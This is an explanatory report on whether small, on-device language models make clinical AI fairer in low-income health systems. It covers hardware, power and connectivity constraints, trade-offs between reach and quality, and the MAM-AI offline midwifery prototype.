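# Small language models for clinical care in low-income health systems: cost, model size and equity

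## Model size, hardware and the clinics in question

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A nurse or clinical officer can type in a patient's symptoms and receive a list of possible diagnoses, a warning about a dose or a suggestion to refer the patient to hospital. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda (Cullinan, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026).

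A clinic can get advice from a small model on a phone or laptop in the consulting room, a mid-sized one on a server in the building, or a large one in a distant data centre, reached over the internet. Supporters of small models argue that they cost less, keep working when the connection drops and are therefore fairer to poor countries. That argument depends partly on the hardware each size of model needs, and partly on who works in the clinics, how often the power fails, and what phones and connections people have.

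### How a model produces an answer

A language model with 4 billion parameters contains 4 billion numbers, which training adjusts little by little until the model's predictions fit its training text. Together, these numbers make "pneumonia" a likely continuation of a note about a child with fever, cough and fast breathing, and "fracture" an unlikely one, though no single number stands for a medical fact. More parameters generally give a model room for more knowledge, including knowledge of languages. In *Multilinguality at the Edge*, Miranda, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey 232 papers on models for phones, laptops and less common languages, and conclude that small models perform worst in languages in which little text exists.

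Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Fever" is usually one token, while a drug name such as "artemether" may take three or four. English averages about four tokens for every three words, so a 300-word consultation note is about 400 tokens. Words in a language that was rare in the training text often break into more pieces. The same note in that language takes longer to process, uses more of a phone's battery, and costs more where a provider charges by the token.

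Inference means running a finished model to get an answer. When a clinical officer submits a patient's history, the program works through the model's parameters to produce the first token of the reply, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. An answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes through the parameters. Training is far more expensive, and the developer does it beforehand in a data centre.

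A model's parameters do not change after training, so they do not reflect later changes to the national malaria guideline. Retrieval addresses this by using a search program to find the passages in a store of documents that are closest to the question (for example, the page that gives artemether-lumefantrine doses by body weight) and passing them to the model with the question. A few hundred pages of guidelines take up very little space, so retrieval can work offline, but it helps only if the search finds the right page.

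Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on a narrower set of examples. ChatDoctor is one of 20 small medical models that Garg, Raza and colleagues (2025) identified in *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare*. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model on exchanges between patients and doctors from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation service. A version for Tanzanian midwives might be trained on questions in Swahili with answers that local specialists had checked. Fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so the fine-tuned model needs no more memory than the original.

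Developers of other models in the same survey took their training examples from abstracts of medical papers, students' flashcards and intensive care notes, and Garg and colleagues considered only models trained on English. Little of this resembles the work of a rural dispensary. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenyan clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) warn that large models are also trained mostly on data from rich countries' health systems and may fit poorly with the diseases, record-keeping and shortages of poorer ones.

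A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download its parameters (also called weights). A hospital can then run the model on its own computer, keep patients' records in the building and fine-tune the model. With a closed model, the company keeps the parameters, and the hospital can only send questions and receive answers.

### Memory and hardware

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the working memory of the phone or computer. The basic rule is simple:

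bytes for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 GB. Phones typically have 6 to 12 GB of memory, according to Miranda and colleagues, and the operating system and other apps need some of it, so this model is too big for many phones. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Four-bit quantisation rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels, with a separate scale for each small group of parameters, and reduces the same model to 2 GB. The rounding can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the task.

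| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Typical hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | A phone with at least 6 GB of memory, or almost any recent laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A desktop computer with one 24 GB graphics card, or (more slowly) a laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A workstation or server with one 48 GB graphics card or two of 24 GB |
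| 400 billion | 800 GB | 200 GB | A data-centre server with about four 80 GB graphics cards |

A graphics card is a processor with its own fast memory, built to do many calculations at once. The hardware in the table has more memory than the weights need, because other data must fit too. Quantised files are usually somewhat larger than the rule predicts, because they also store the scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision.

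The program also stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. BioMistral, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, as Garg and colleagues list. In the simplest design, the cache holds two such sets of numbers per layer, at two bytes per number. Each token therefore takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte, and the 4,096 tokens that BioMistral can process at once (its context window) take 2.1 GB. BioMistral's family of models shares part of this storage and needs only about a quarter as much. Even so, a long patient record with several pages of guideline attached can fill the memory of a phone that holds the weights with room to spare. Newer models can process far longer texts, but only on hardware with enough memory for the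 cache.

Memory limits speed as well. The device has to read all the model's weights once for each token it generates. According to Miranda and colleagues, the graphics chips in phones can read 26 to 63 GB per second, so a 2 GB model can produce at most about 13 to 31 tokens per second. A 200-token answer therefore takes at least 6 to 15 seconds. A 15 GB model, if it fitted, would take about 50 seconds to two minutes, which is a long time in a consultation. Data-centre graphics cards can read thousands of gigabytes per second.

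Researchers define "small" differently. Garg and colleagues set the limit at 7 billion parameters because larger models usually need a high-end graphics card, and they note that earlier studies went up to 20 billion. Others define small models as 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest of their day, so the limit changes every year. Miranda and colleagues assign models of up to 8 billion parameters to phones, 8 to 80 billion to mid-range graphics cards, and larger ones to data centres. For clinics, a workable division is to call models of up to about 10 billion parameters small and those of about 20 to 120 billion mid-sized. At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes 5 GB, while mid-sized models take 10 to 60 GB and so need one or a few graphics cards. The World Bank's term "small AI", used in *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), is broader and covers any practical, affordable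 tool that runs on everyday devices, including apps that diagnose crop pests from photographs.

Open-weight models vary widely in size, although discussions of AI for poor countries often treat "open" and "small" as the same thing. Tiny Aya, which covers 70 languages, has 3.35 billion parameters and takes about 1.7 GB at 4 bits. But the strongest open-weight models are very large. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, released by another Chinese company in 2025, has about a trillion. At 4 bits, their weights take roughly 336 GB and 500 GB. Both use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network (37 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V3). This greatly reduces computation, but the whole model normally still has to be in memory. A health ministry is free to download such a model,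 but it needs a data centre, its own or somebody else's, to run it.

### On the device, on a local server or in the cloud

A model that runs on a phone or laptop needs a charged battery but no connection once it is installed. In low-income countries, however, the average mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 GB of data a month, according to the UN agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026). Downloading a 2 GB model would use more than half of that, and each new version means another download. A programme can avoid this by loading the phones at a district office, but it still has to replace broken and stolen phones, keep every phone on the same version, and collect the model's answers from each device if anyone is to check them.

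A local server is one computer with a graphics card that serves all the consulting rooms over the building's network. Staff can use cheap phones or old computers because the model runs on the server, and the model can be several times larger than a phone could hold. The server can run day to day without the internet, but it needs mains power or a large battery for as long as the clinic is open, protection from heat and dust, and someone who can restart, repair and secure it. A district hospital may employ such a person, but a dispensary with two nurses will not. A ministry could place the server at the hospital and let the surrounding clinics use it, but those clinics would then depend on a connection to the hospital.

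With a cloud model, the provider handles the hardware and the updates. The clinic needs a device with a screen, a little power and a working connection during the consultation. The connection can be slow, because a question and answer totalling 2,000 tokens come to about 10 kilobytes of text, which a 3G network carries easily. Without any signal, though, the clinic can't use the model. Agweyu and colleagues describe how Penda Health, a company with clinics in and around Nairobi, built its AI tool into an electronic medical record that already ran in the cloud. In clinics like these, the tool adds little new dependence on the internet, because staff already need a connection to open a patient's file. It would add more in a clinic that keeps its records on paper.

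A phone could also combine these arrangements, using a small model when offline and sending harder questions to a large one when it has a signal. Open-weight models can also run in the cloud, where many providers offer them.

### The health workers

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Agweyu and colleagues, who give these figures, explain that clinical officers therefore deliver much of the primary care in Kenya and many other countries. These officers hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often have no senior colleague to consult. Community health workers, who have even less training, treat common illnesses in villages and refer other patients to a clinic. Rwanda has more than 60,000 of them, and about 70% of the cases they handle are malaria, according to the minister Cullinan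 quotes. A tool for community health workers can cover far less medicine than one for clinical officers, who may see patients with a skin rash, high blood pressure and a sick newborn within an hour.

The shortage extends well beyond doctors. According to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership, a World Health Organization study published in May 2026 found that the WHO African Region had 5.72 million health workers in 2024, up from 4.3 million in 2018 but only 46% of the number it needed. Ghana News Agency's *Africa’s Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026) gives a much lower total from the same study, 2.67 million, and a density of 23.7 workers per 10,000 people. The lower total probably leaves out some occupations. Only that total matches the density, because the two figures imply a population of about 1.13 billion, which is roughly right for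 the region. Fifteen countries together lost nearly 200,000 nurses and 3,500 doctors in two years, mostly to retirement and migration.

At the same time, some 943,000 trained health workers in the region had no job. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) attributes the crisis to failures of employment, distribution and retention as well as training. This matters for any argument for AI based on the lack of staff, because in a district where qualified nurses are out of work because nobody can pay them, the money for an AI tool could instead be spent on hiring them.

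### Electricity

Nearly a billion people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries depend on health facilities with unreliable electricity (about 478 million) or none (about 433 million), according to *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* (Vinci, Kwong and colleagues, 2026). In sub-Saharan Africa, at least 15% of facilities have no electricity and only 40% have a reliable supply. Among hospitals, half have a reliable supply, according to WHO's *Electricity in health-care facilities* (2023). These percentages come from national surveys from 2015 to 2022 and may be out of date, and Vinci and colleagues caution that data on the subject are scarce and often rest on estimates. More recently, *World Health Day 2026* (Severi, 2026) reported that 100,000 facilities in the region lack adequate power.

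The reliability of grid power varies widely between health facilities. Sensors in 210 Kenyan facilities recorded an average of 1.33 outages a day, with a median length of just over a minute. In 93 Nigerian facilities there were about two a day, typically lasting six minutes. In 25 facilities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo there were fewer, but half of them lasted more than 13 minutes. A phone or laptop can run on its battery through outages like these, but a server shuts down at once unless it has a backup battery. Voltage may be a worse problem for servers than outages. In the Nigerian facilities, it was within 10% of its proper level only 27% of the time, and Vinci and colleagues name poor-quality power as one of the main causes of broken medical equipment. Some facilities with a grid connection have no power for 4,600 hours a year, more than half the time, according to *Barriers,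 facilitators and strategies for implementing on-site hospital solar power*.

The amount of power matters too. Vinci and colleagues estimate that a primary care facility may need less than 20 kilowatt-hours a day for all uses, including lights, water, laboratory equipment and sterilisation. A server that draws 500 watts around the clock would use 12 kilowatt-hours a day, or 60% of that amount. Running it for nine hours a day would use 4.5 kilowatt-hours. Fully charging a phone takes only about 0.02 kilowatt-hours.

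Solar panels with batteries are now often the cheapest power supply for a remote clinic, but many of these systems fail within two to three years because nobody maintains them, according to *When the Lights Went Out* (2026) by ESMAP, the World Bank's energy programme. It describes a dispensary at Munje, on the Kenyan coast, where the batteries wore out and complaints to the ministries brought no replacement. When the power failed during a delivery at three in the morning, the nurses lit the room with a mobile phone. A local AI server in such a clinic would need the same kind of upkeep, and there is little reason to expect that anyone would provide it.

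### Connections and phones

ITU estimates that about 2 billion people are offline in 2026. In low-income countries 32% of people use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. The figures for Africa vary with the definition. ITU estimated that 36% of Africans were online in 2025, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, counts only people who use mobile internet on their own device, and puts the figure at 28% in *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026).

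According to the same GSMA release, mobile broadband networks reach 92% of Africa's population. Most people who are offline live within range of a signal but lack a suitable phone, the money for one or the skills to use it. The 28% is the relevant figure for a service that patients use at home, but a clinic needs only one connected device for all its patients, so the 92% is a better guide for a cloud model used there. Even the 92% is too optimistic, because coverage on a map does not guarantee a working signal, and the remaining 8% live mostly in remote places, where clinics have the least help from elsewhere. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, warned in January 2026 that many African primary care facilities have no internet connection. Cullinan reports that he counted this among the "very basic problems" to solve before AI tools can spread.

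Phone ownership limits the use of small models as much as cloud ones. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, according to the ITU. Only 24% of Africa's population owned a smartphone in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Malinga (2026) reports in *Smartphone gap keeps African women offline* that 34% of women in sub-Saharan Africa own one. This share is higher than the figure for the whole population, probably because it leaves out children. Women there are 22% less likely than men to own a smartphone, which puts men at about 44%. The gender gap in mobile internet use is wider in rural areas (34%) than in cities (21%). These gaps would affect a programme that expects community health workers to use their own phones, since many of those workers are rural women.

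A smartphone also needs enough memory to run a model. Miranda and colleagues observe that most phones in use in these regions are low-end, and the cheapest phones on sale have well under the 6 GB of memory that a 4-billion-parameter model needs. These phones can send questions to a cloud model wherever they have a signal, but they cannot run a small model themselves. The gap may widen, because memory chips more than doubled in price in the six months to early 2026, and GSMA (2026) expects the cheapest phones to be affected most.

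## The argument that small models are fairer to poor countries

By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Supporters of small models attribute much of this gap to AI companies building for places with better infrastructure. Lelapa AI, a South African developer of language models, argues that companies racing to build ever larger models assume infrastructure that much of the world does not have. On this view, a model that fits on a phone would serve clinics that lack this infrastructure.

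Few supporters state the whole argument, but their writings together contain four premises and a conclusion. Each premise depends on facts that a health ministry could check.

| Step in the argument | Facts it depends on |
|---|---|
| Cost and poor infrastructure keep clinics from using AI. | What stops a given clinic today: price, signal, power or something else, such as a lack of staff |
| Small models remove these barriers. | Whether the clinic has devices that can run one, and someone to look after them |
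| Their advice is good enough to do more good than harm. | How patients fare with the model, compared with the care they would otherwise get |
| Local control of the model matters. | How much control a small model gives that a large open-weight one does not |
| So small models spread the benefits of AI more fairly. | Whether the extra patients they reach are those who now get the least care |

Garg and colleagues, in their survey of small medical models, call them tools of "democratization" that can work in rural clinics and mobile health units and so reduce digital disparities. Much of their reasoning concerns efficiency. They place small models at the "knee" of the curve relating performance to resources, roughly the point after which each extra parameter adds little performance. That is a reason to expect good value for money, but it doesn't show who will benefit or whether the advice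 is good enough for a patient with no other source of care.

African advocates more often start from the problem of failed internet connections. Alonge (2026), in *Why Small AI Models Could Power Health Care Where Big Tech Cannot*, recalls trying to demonstrate a scanner that checks whether medicines are genuine. For one scan, the data took more than five minutes to travel from Cape Town to a server in Virginia and back. His engineers shrank the model within two hours, and he gave the demonstration from his phone without a connection. Whitehead (2026), in *Offline-First AI Is the Only Kind That Makes Sense for Nigerian Healthcare*, draws a rule for the whole country from this kind of experience.

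The World Bank has given the idea its widest audience. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said at the launch of the 2026 report that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. The Bank calls the alternative "small AI".

### Two meanings of "small"

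The World Bank counts two kinds of system as small AI. The first is a model that has few parameters or does a single narrow job, and can run offline on a phone or laptop. The second is a large model in a distant data centre that a user, such as a nurse, can reach by voice call or text message from a basic phone.

Earlier statements about small AI already mixed model size with affordability and access. Sangbu Kim and Christine Zhenwei Qiang, who lead the World Bank's digital work, define small AI as "affordable, accessible, and context specific" and write that it does not need massive infrastructure. One of their main examples is Rori, a mathematics tutor that Ghanaian pupils use over WhatsApp for about $5 each a year. But according to the 2026 report, Rori runs on a large model in the cloud.

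| Application | Task | Model | Connection needed | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Identifies crop diseases from a photograph of a leaf | Small, on the phone | None | No |
| Cough Against TB | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough | Small, on the phone | None | No |
| PROMPTS | Answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Swahili | Small, on a server | Text messages | Yes |
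| Rori | Teaches mathematics | Large, in the cloud | Text messages | Yes |
| Ask Viamo Anything | Answers spoken questions on health, farming and other subjects | Large, in the cloud | Voice call | Yes |

None of the five applications is an offline language model that advises health workers, which is what the fairness argument for clinics requires. Some of the applications work offline, but all the language models need a network.

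Tuberculosis screening, the health example in the World Bank's brief of April 2026, is weak support for the argument that small models are fairer to poor countries. Cough Against TB, which the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI developed with the government, flagged nine in ten of the people who had the disease, though that figure does not show how many healthy people it also flagged. The application sorts coughs into two groups, and a laboratory test then confirms or corrects the result, so it is fairly simple to test. A language model is harder to test because it can receive any question and give any answer, including a wrong dose that no later test will catch.

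PROMPTS, a closer example, answers mothers' questions using UlizaLlama, a Swahili model adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women with access to the service learned more and sought care more often than those without it, and over 3 million people have since enrolled. But answering mothers' questions is a different task from helping a clinical officer choose a treatment.

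Health workers can also use small AI in the second sense. In July 2025 PATH, a global health organisation, and Viamo, a Canadian social enterprise, announced a trial of a toll-free line in two Nigerian states (PATH, *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*, 2025). Community health workers call with questions about diagnosis and treatment, and large language models answer them. Callers don't need a smartphone or an internet connection. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, recommends that African governments offer AI by text message because it would work on the simple phones that poor households already own.

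A large model can reach anyone with a basic phone and a signal by text message or voice call, so fair access depends less on small models. Both services have limits. A text message holds 160 characters, so a 200-token answer in English would take about six messages, and the user cannot send a photograph of a rash. A voice call avoids the typing but leaves the health worker with no written dose to check.

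### Cost and connections as the barrier

Supporters of small models often point out that the cost of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, one with 3.8 billion could match it, according to the World Bank, so a program that once needed a data centre could run on a good phone. But the price of using such a model over the internet fell even faster in those two years, from about $20 per million tokens to $0.07. At the lower price, a dollar buys about 7,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. For advice at that level, the charge for the model no longer keeps a clinic from using AI, though devices, connections, training and supervision still cost money.

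Poor internet connections are a better reason to prefer small models, but how much bandwidth a clinic needs depends on what it sends. A health worker in Ajiolo, in Nigeria's Kogi State, told the technology news site TechCity that the clinic is lucky to get a 2G signal and that one WhatsApp photo can take half an hour to send. Alonge's medicine scanner would be useless there without an offline version. A written question and its answer total about 10 kilobytes, perhaps a tenth to a thirtieth of the size of a compressed photo, so they would take one to three minutes over the same connection. That is slow but usable if the patient can wait. When Ajiolo has no signal at all, only a model running in the clinic would help.

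Running a model on a phone removes the need for an internet connection, but health workers then need a phone that can run it. ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, compares the budgets of national computing projects with the price of phones. Canada's $2 billion programme for domestic AI computing would pay for 50 million smartphones at $40 each, and the budget of India's $1.25 billion AI mission could buy every community health worker in Africa a handset with a chip for running AI models. The two phones are very different, and the $40 one could not run a 4-billion-parameter model.

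Some models are small enough for cheap phones. InkubaLM, which Lelapa AI built for African languages, has 400 million parameters and would take up only about 0.2 GB at 4 bits. Lelapa AI's *Africa’s First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller* suggests that clinics could use it to offer support in several languages without the cloud. That is a simpler task than advising on a diagnosis. Programmes that use phones with less memory have to limit their models to simpler tasks.

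Low running costs also do not guarantee that anyone will build the tool. The World Bank points out that an application for poor people may never earn back its development cost, because its users cannot pay what it is worth to them. Adapting a model to a language with few wealthy speakers has the same problem. Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI* (2026) describes one way to pay for such tools. Rwanda and Ghana are adding AI diagnostic tests to their national health insurance, and a payment of $1 or $2 per test could support a service after a donor's grant ends. These payments could fund either a large or a small model.

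### Whether the advice is good enough

Even the supporters disagree about quality. Garg and colleagues write that small specialised models can outperform large ones in clinical work, but they also call it an open question whether small models match large ones on particular medical tasks. They found few long-term studies of small models in actual use. The World Bank says that small AI is less capable, especially in complex or open-ended tasks, and fails more often in unfamiliar conditions. It recommends matching the model to the risk and demanding much more of a tool that screens for disease than of one for everyday tasks. A primary care consultation is open-ended and a mistake can be fatal, so by that standard clinical advice is among the last tasks a small model should be given without strong evidence.

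Such evidence is rare for models of any size. The Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. A large model may also be a poor fit for a clinic. One AI tool for medical decisions in Nigeria tended to recommend more laboratory tests than were appropriate, because its recommendations reflected medical practice in rich countries. A small model that specialists have fine-tuned on local cases might avoid this. On one narrow task, flagging hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, a small fine-tuned model beat a far larger one. That result would need to be tested in medicine, but it shows that parameter count is a poor guide to quality on a specific local task.

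But if the small model gives worse advice, a programme that puts it in rural dispensaries while city hospitals use frontier models would give the poorest patients second-class care. Those dispensaries also have the fewest people able to catch the model's mistakes. A doctor can often recognise a bad suggestion and ignore it, but a community health worker with a few weeks' training may follow it.

*Ethical Implications of Small Language Models (SLMs) in Healthcare Applications* (Denecke, Vagliano and colleagues, 2026) reports similar worries from a workshop with 13 participants. They warned that biased training data could harm minorities and people with rare conditions, and that clinicians might rely too much on the models' answers. Only one participant had a background in medicine and only one worked in Africa, so the warnings can guide what researchers look for in clinics but are not evidence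 of how often these problems happen.

Defenders of small models reply to critics that the models should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes a midwife or clinical officer who must manage a complicated delivery or a newborn's emergency alone, hours from the nearest hospital, with no senior doctor to phone. A frontier model is not available to that patient, so the small model only has to improve on what the midwife would do with her training and a printed guideline. Human care is also an imperfect standard. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) found that answers from large models scored higher than those of Rwandan clinicians.

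The reply that a small model is better than nothing is right for some clinics, but fewer than its defenders suggest. A clinic in Nairobi that keeps its records in the cloud can already use a large model, so a worse one would be a loss. Services like the Nigerian hotline let health workers use a large model with only a voice signal and a basic phone. "Better than nothing" is the right test only where health workers have no way to reach a larger model, or where the connection fails too often to rely on.

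People also disagree about what fairness means, and better data would not settle that. If rural patients gain a little from small models while urban patients gain a lot from large ones, both groups are better off but the gap between them grows. Someone who cares about how the worst-off fare will welcome this, but someone who cares about equal treatment may not, especially if a ministry decides the small model is sufficient and stops trying to connect its rural clinics. The World Bank seems aware of this danger, since it describes "good enough" as a floor to build on.

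### Weighing reach against quality

Much of the dispute comes down to two quantities. Reach is the share of patients whose health worker can actually use the tool during the consultation. Net benefit is the average good the tool does per patient reached, minus the harm, compared with the care that patient would have had without it. If both models would do some good overall, the small one does more when

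small model's reach × its net benefit > large model's reach × its net benefit

or, after dividing both sides,

small model's net benefit ÷ large model's net benefit > large model's reach ÷ small model's reach

Suppose that a small model reaches 90% of patients and a large cloud model reaches 60%. All numbers in this example are illustrative. To match the large model's total benefit, the small model needs at least two-thirds of its net benefit per patient reached, because 60 ÷ 90 is two-thirds.

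Providing two-thirds of the large model's net benefit per patient reached is harder than helping two-thirds as many patients, because a less accurate model both helps fewer patients and harms more. Suppose that for every 100 patients reached, the large model improves care for ten and worsens it for one, a net gain of nine, while the small model improves care for eight and worsens it for two, a net gain of six. In a district of 1,000 patients where the large model reaches 600 and the small one 900, each produces a net gain of 54. If the small model harms three patients in 100 instead of two, its total drops to 45, even though it still helps 80% as many patients per 100 reached as the large model does.

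The result also depends on how much weight is given to harm. A missed case of meningitis may well matter more than two better-chosen antibiotics. If a worsened case counts as much as two improved ones, the large model's total in the original example is 48 and the small model's is 36. If a model does more harm than good, using it for more patients increases the net harm.

Reach is as uncertain as quality. Mobile broadband nominally covers over 90% of Africa's population, while many phones are too weak to run a useful small model. If the cloud model reached 85% of patients, the small one would need 94% of its net benefit per patient to match it. If the small model reached only half of patients, because clinics lacked suitable phones or didn't keep them working, it would have to give better advice than the large one. A programme can raise its reach by buying phones, so reach depends partly on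 its budget.

Concern for fairness can change which model is preferable even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the small model harms three in 100, leaving a net gain of five per 100, and serves the 600 connected patients plus 300 unconnected ones. The connected patients gain 30 in total and the unconnected ones 15. With the large model, the connected patients gain 54 and the others nothing. The small model is therefore preferable only if a gain to an unconnected patient counts for more than 1.6 times the same gain to a connected one. Many people would accept that weighting for patients who have no other source of advice, but others would not.

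However, a ministry could use both models in the district, the large one for the 600 connected patients and the small one for the 300 that the cloud does not reach. With the original figures, the total rises from 54 to 72. Nobody gets worse advice than they could otherwise have had, so the objection about second-class care is much weaker. The ministry would have to install, test and maintain a second system, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many patients the cloud actually fails to reach.

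### Control and dependence on suppliers

Computing power is even more concentrated than AI use. High-income countries have 77% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent space to several customers, and low-income countries have less than 0.1%, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. High-income countries also produce 87% of notable AI models. Africa has 18% of the world's people but under 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to GSMA's *Looking beyond the cloud*. Five American companies plan to spend over $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

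A clinic that uses a closed cloud model depends on a foreign company, which can raise the price, withdraw the model or change how it behaves. In an article on the Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme for 1,000 African clinics, ICTworks asks where the model will run, since OpenAI's standard service sends questions to computers in the United States by default. ICTworks would prefer small models that run on the phones people already carry. Another ICTworks article argues that this puts both the computing and the control where the user is.

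Yet most of these small models come from the same few companies. Crane AI Labs, which aims to build "sovereign, offline-first" AI for sub-Saharan Africa, adapted its first model from Google's Gemma 3 1B, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. Crane's assistant for Ugandan health workers, EaseHealth, uses Google's medical model MedGemma, and PROMPTS depends on Meta's Llama. InkubaLM is an exception, because Lelapa AI trained it from scratch on five African languages.

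These developers depend on the companies continuing to publish new models, so a programme that counts on a free upgrade every year may not get one. The companies are already becoming less willing to publish. The share of notable new models with open weights or code fell from a peak of 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, according to the World Bank. Meta has paused work on its most powerful open model and released a newer model, Muse Spark, as a closed product.

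But depending on a company for the next model is a much milder problem than depending on it for every answer. A clinic that has downloaded a model under an open licence can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or loses interest. How much the clinic loses without the next version depends on the work. The World Bank's main examples of areas that need the newest models are fraud detection and cyberdefence, where criminals keep improving their methods. Malaria changes more slowly, and retrieval can give an old model new treatment guidelines. A three-year-old model that local specialists have tested might serve a dispensary well, though a better one would probably exist.

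None of these advantages comes from a model's size. A health ministry has as much legal control over a very large open-weight model as over a small one, provided it can find a data centre to run the large one. The World Bank suggests that countries share regional data centres and run open models there, which would give them large models with less dependence on a single foreign supplier. The centres would still need imported chips, as phones do, and a connection to each clinic. Small models offer more local control only where countries cannot afford such a centre or the clinic cannot connect to it.

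A country that runs its own models also has to maintain and secure them, and the Bank warns that a badly run local system may protect data less well than a good foreign cloud. The argument for accepting this burden, published in Global Voices, is that governments that insist on local data and local ownership of models are building "strategic assets". This is plausible for a ministry with engineers to spare, but a clinic gains little from owning a model that nobody there can repair.

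### Staff, drugs and power

Many people who work in African health systems think that model size is a minor question. Eromonsele (2026) reports in *Digital tools alone cannot fix Nigeria's health system* that experts made this point at a digital health conference in Abuja in July 2026. TechCity's article on Nigerian primary care predicts that a sophisticated diagnostic tool at the health centre in Kawo would become "an expensive dust collector". A correct malaria diagnosis does little good if the clinic has run out of malaria drugs, and advice to refer a woman in labour does little if there is no transport.

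The World Bank largely agrees, writing that electricity, internet access and education arguably matter even more than computing power and data. It also describes how removing one obstacle tends to expose another. When clinics began using an AI tool that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs, the tool rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' pictures because the lighting differed from that in its training images. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute in the clinics, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours. A model on the device would have avoided the upload problems but not the lighting problem.

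Supporters can answer that power lines and medical schools take decades to build, while a phone with a model on it takes days to set up and very little power to charge. Shortages also give no reason to prefer a large model, since advice from either is useless if the drug is missing. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks clinics must have everything else in place before they try AI.

Shortages do weaken the case for the small model in one respect, because they are worst in the remote clinics that give it its wider reach. In the earlier example, the two models tied when the small one produced a net gain of six per 100 patients everywhere. If shortages of supplies and transport cut that gain to three per 100 among the 300 unconnected patients, the small model's total falls from 54 to 45, below the large model's, even though the quality of neither model has changed. Counting the patients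 a small model can reach therefore overstates its value unless those patients can also get the treatment it recommends.

Some clinics may benefit most from AI used outside the consulting room. In Sierra Leone, a machine learning tool that helps manage the supply chain increased access to essential medicines by 19%, according to the World Bank. Such tools run in central offices, so they need far fewer devices and connections than a chatbot in every clinic.

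## A model on a phone for midwives in Zanzibar

MAM-AI, a research prototype from June 2026, is an offline assistant for health workers, a type of tool missing from the World Bank's examples. It runs on an Android phone or tablet, answers nurses' clinical questions and cites the guideline passages it used. Its developers tested the search, the language model and the hardware separately, so their results show how good a 4-billion-parameter model's advice is and what limits its quality.

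Nurses provide the midwifery care in Zanzibar's public health facilities and lack access to evidence-based information, according to *MAM*AI*, a newsletter article from the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute. They learned basic midwifery in their nursing course but are not specialist midwives. The guidelines they need are long, and the internet connection is intermittent. Swissinfo reported that the project originally aimed to give them Meditron, a language model built for medicine. The prototype instead uses Gemma 4 E4B, a general open-weight model from Google.

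### From question to answer

In one of the developers' recorded examples, a nurse types in the case of a 20-year-old woman who is in her second trimester and has severe nausea, and asks how to treat her.

The app uses a separate small model, EmbeddingGemma (300 million parameters), to convert the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings, so a question about nausea gets an embedding similar to that of a passage about vomiting in pregnancy, even if they share few words. The app stores ready-made embeddings for 63,650 passages from 87 documents, including guidelines from WHO, Médecins Sans Frontières and the health ministries of Tanzania and Zanzibar, as well as midwifery textbooks.

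The app then compares the question with every passage, using a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the embeddings of the question and the passage, q · p is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |q| and |p| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The whole search takes about 1.7 seconds.

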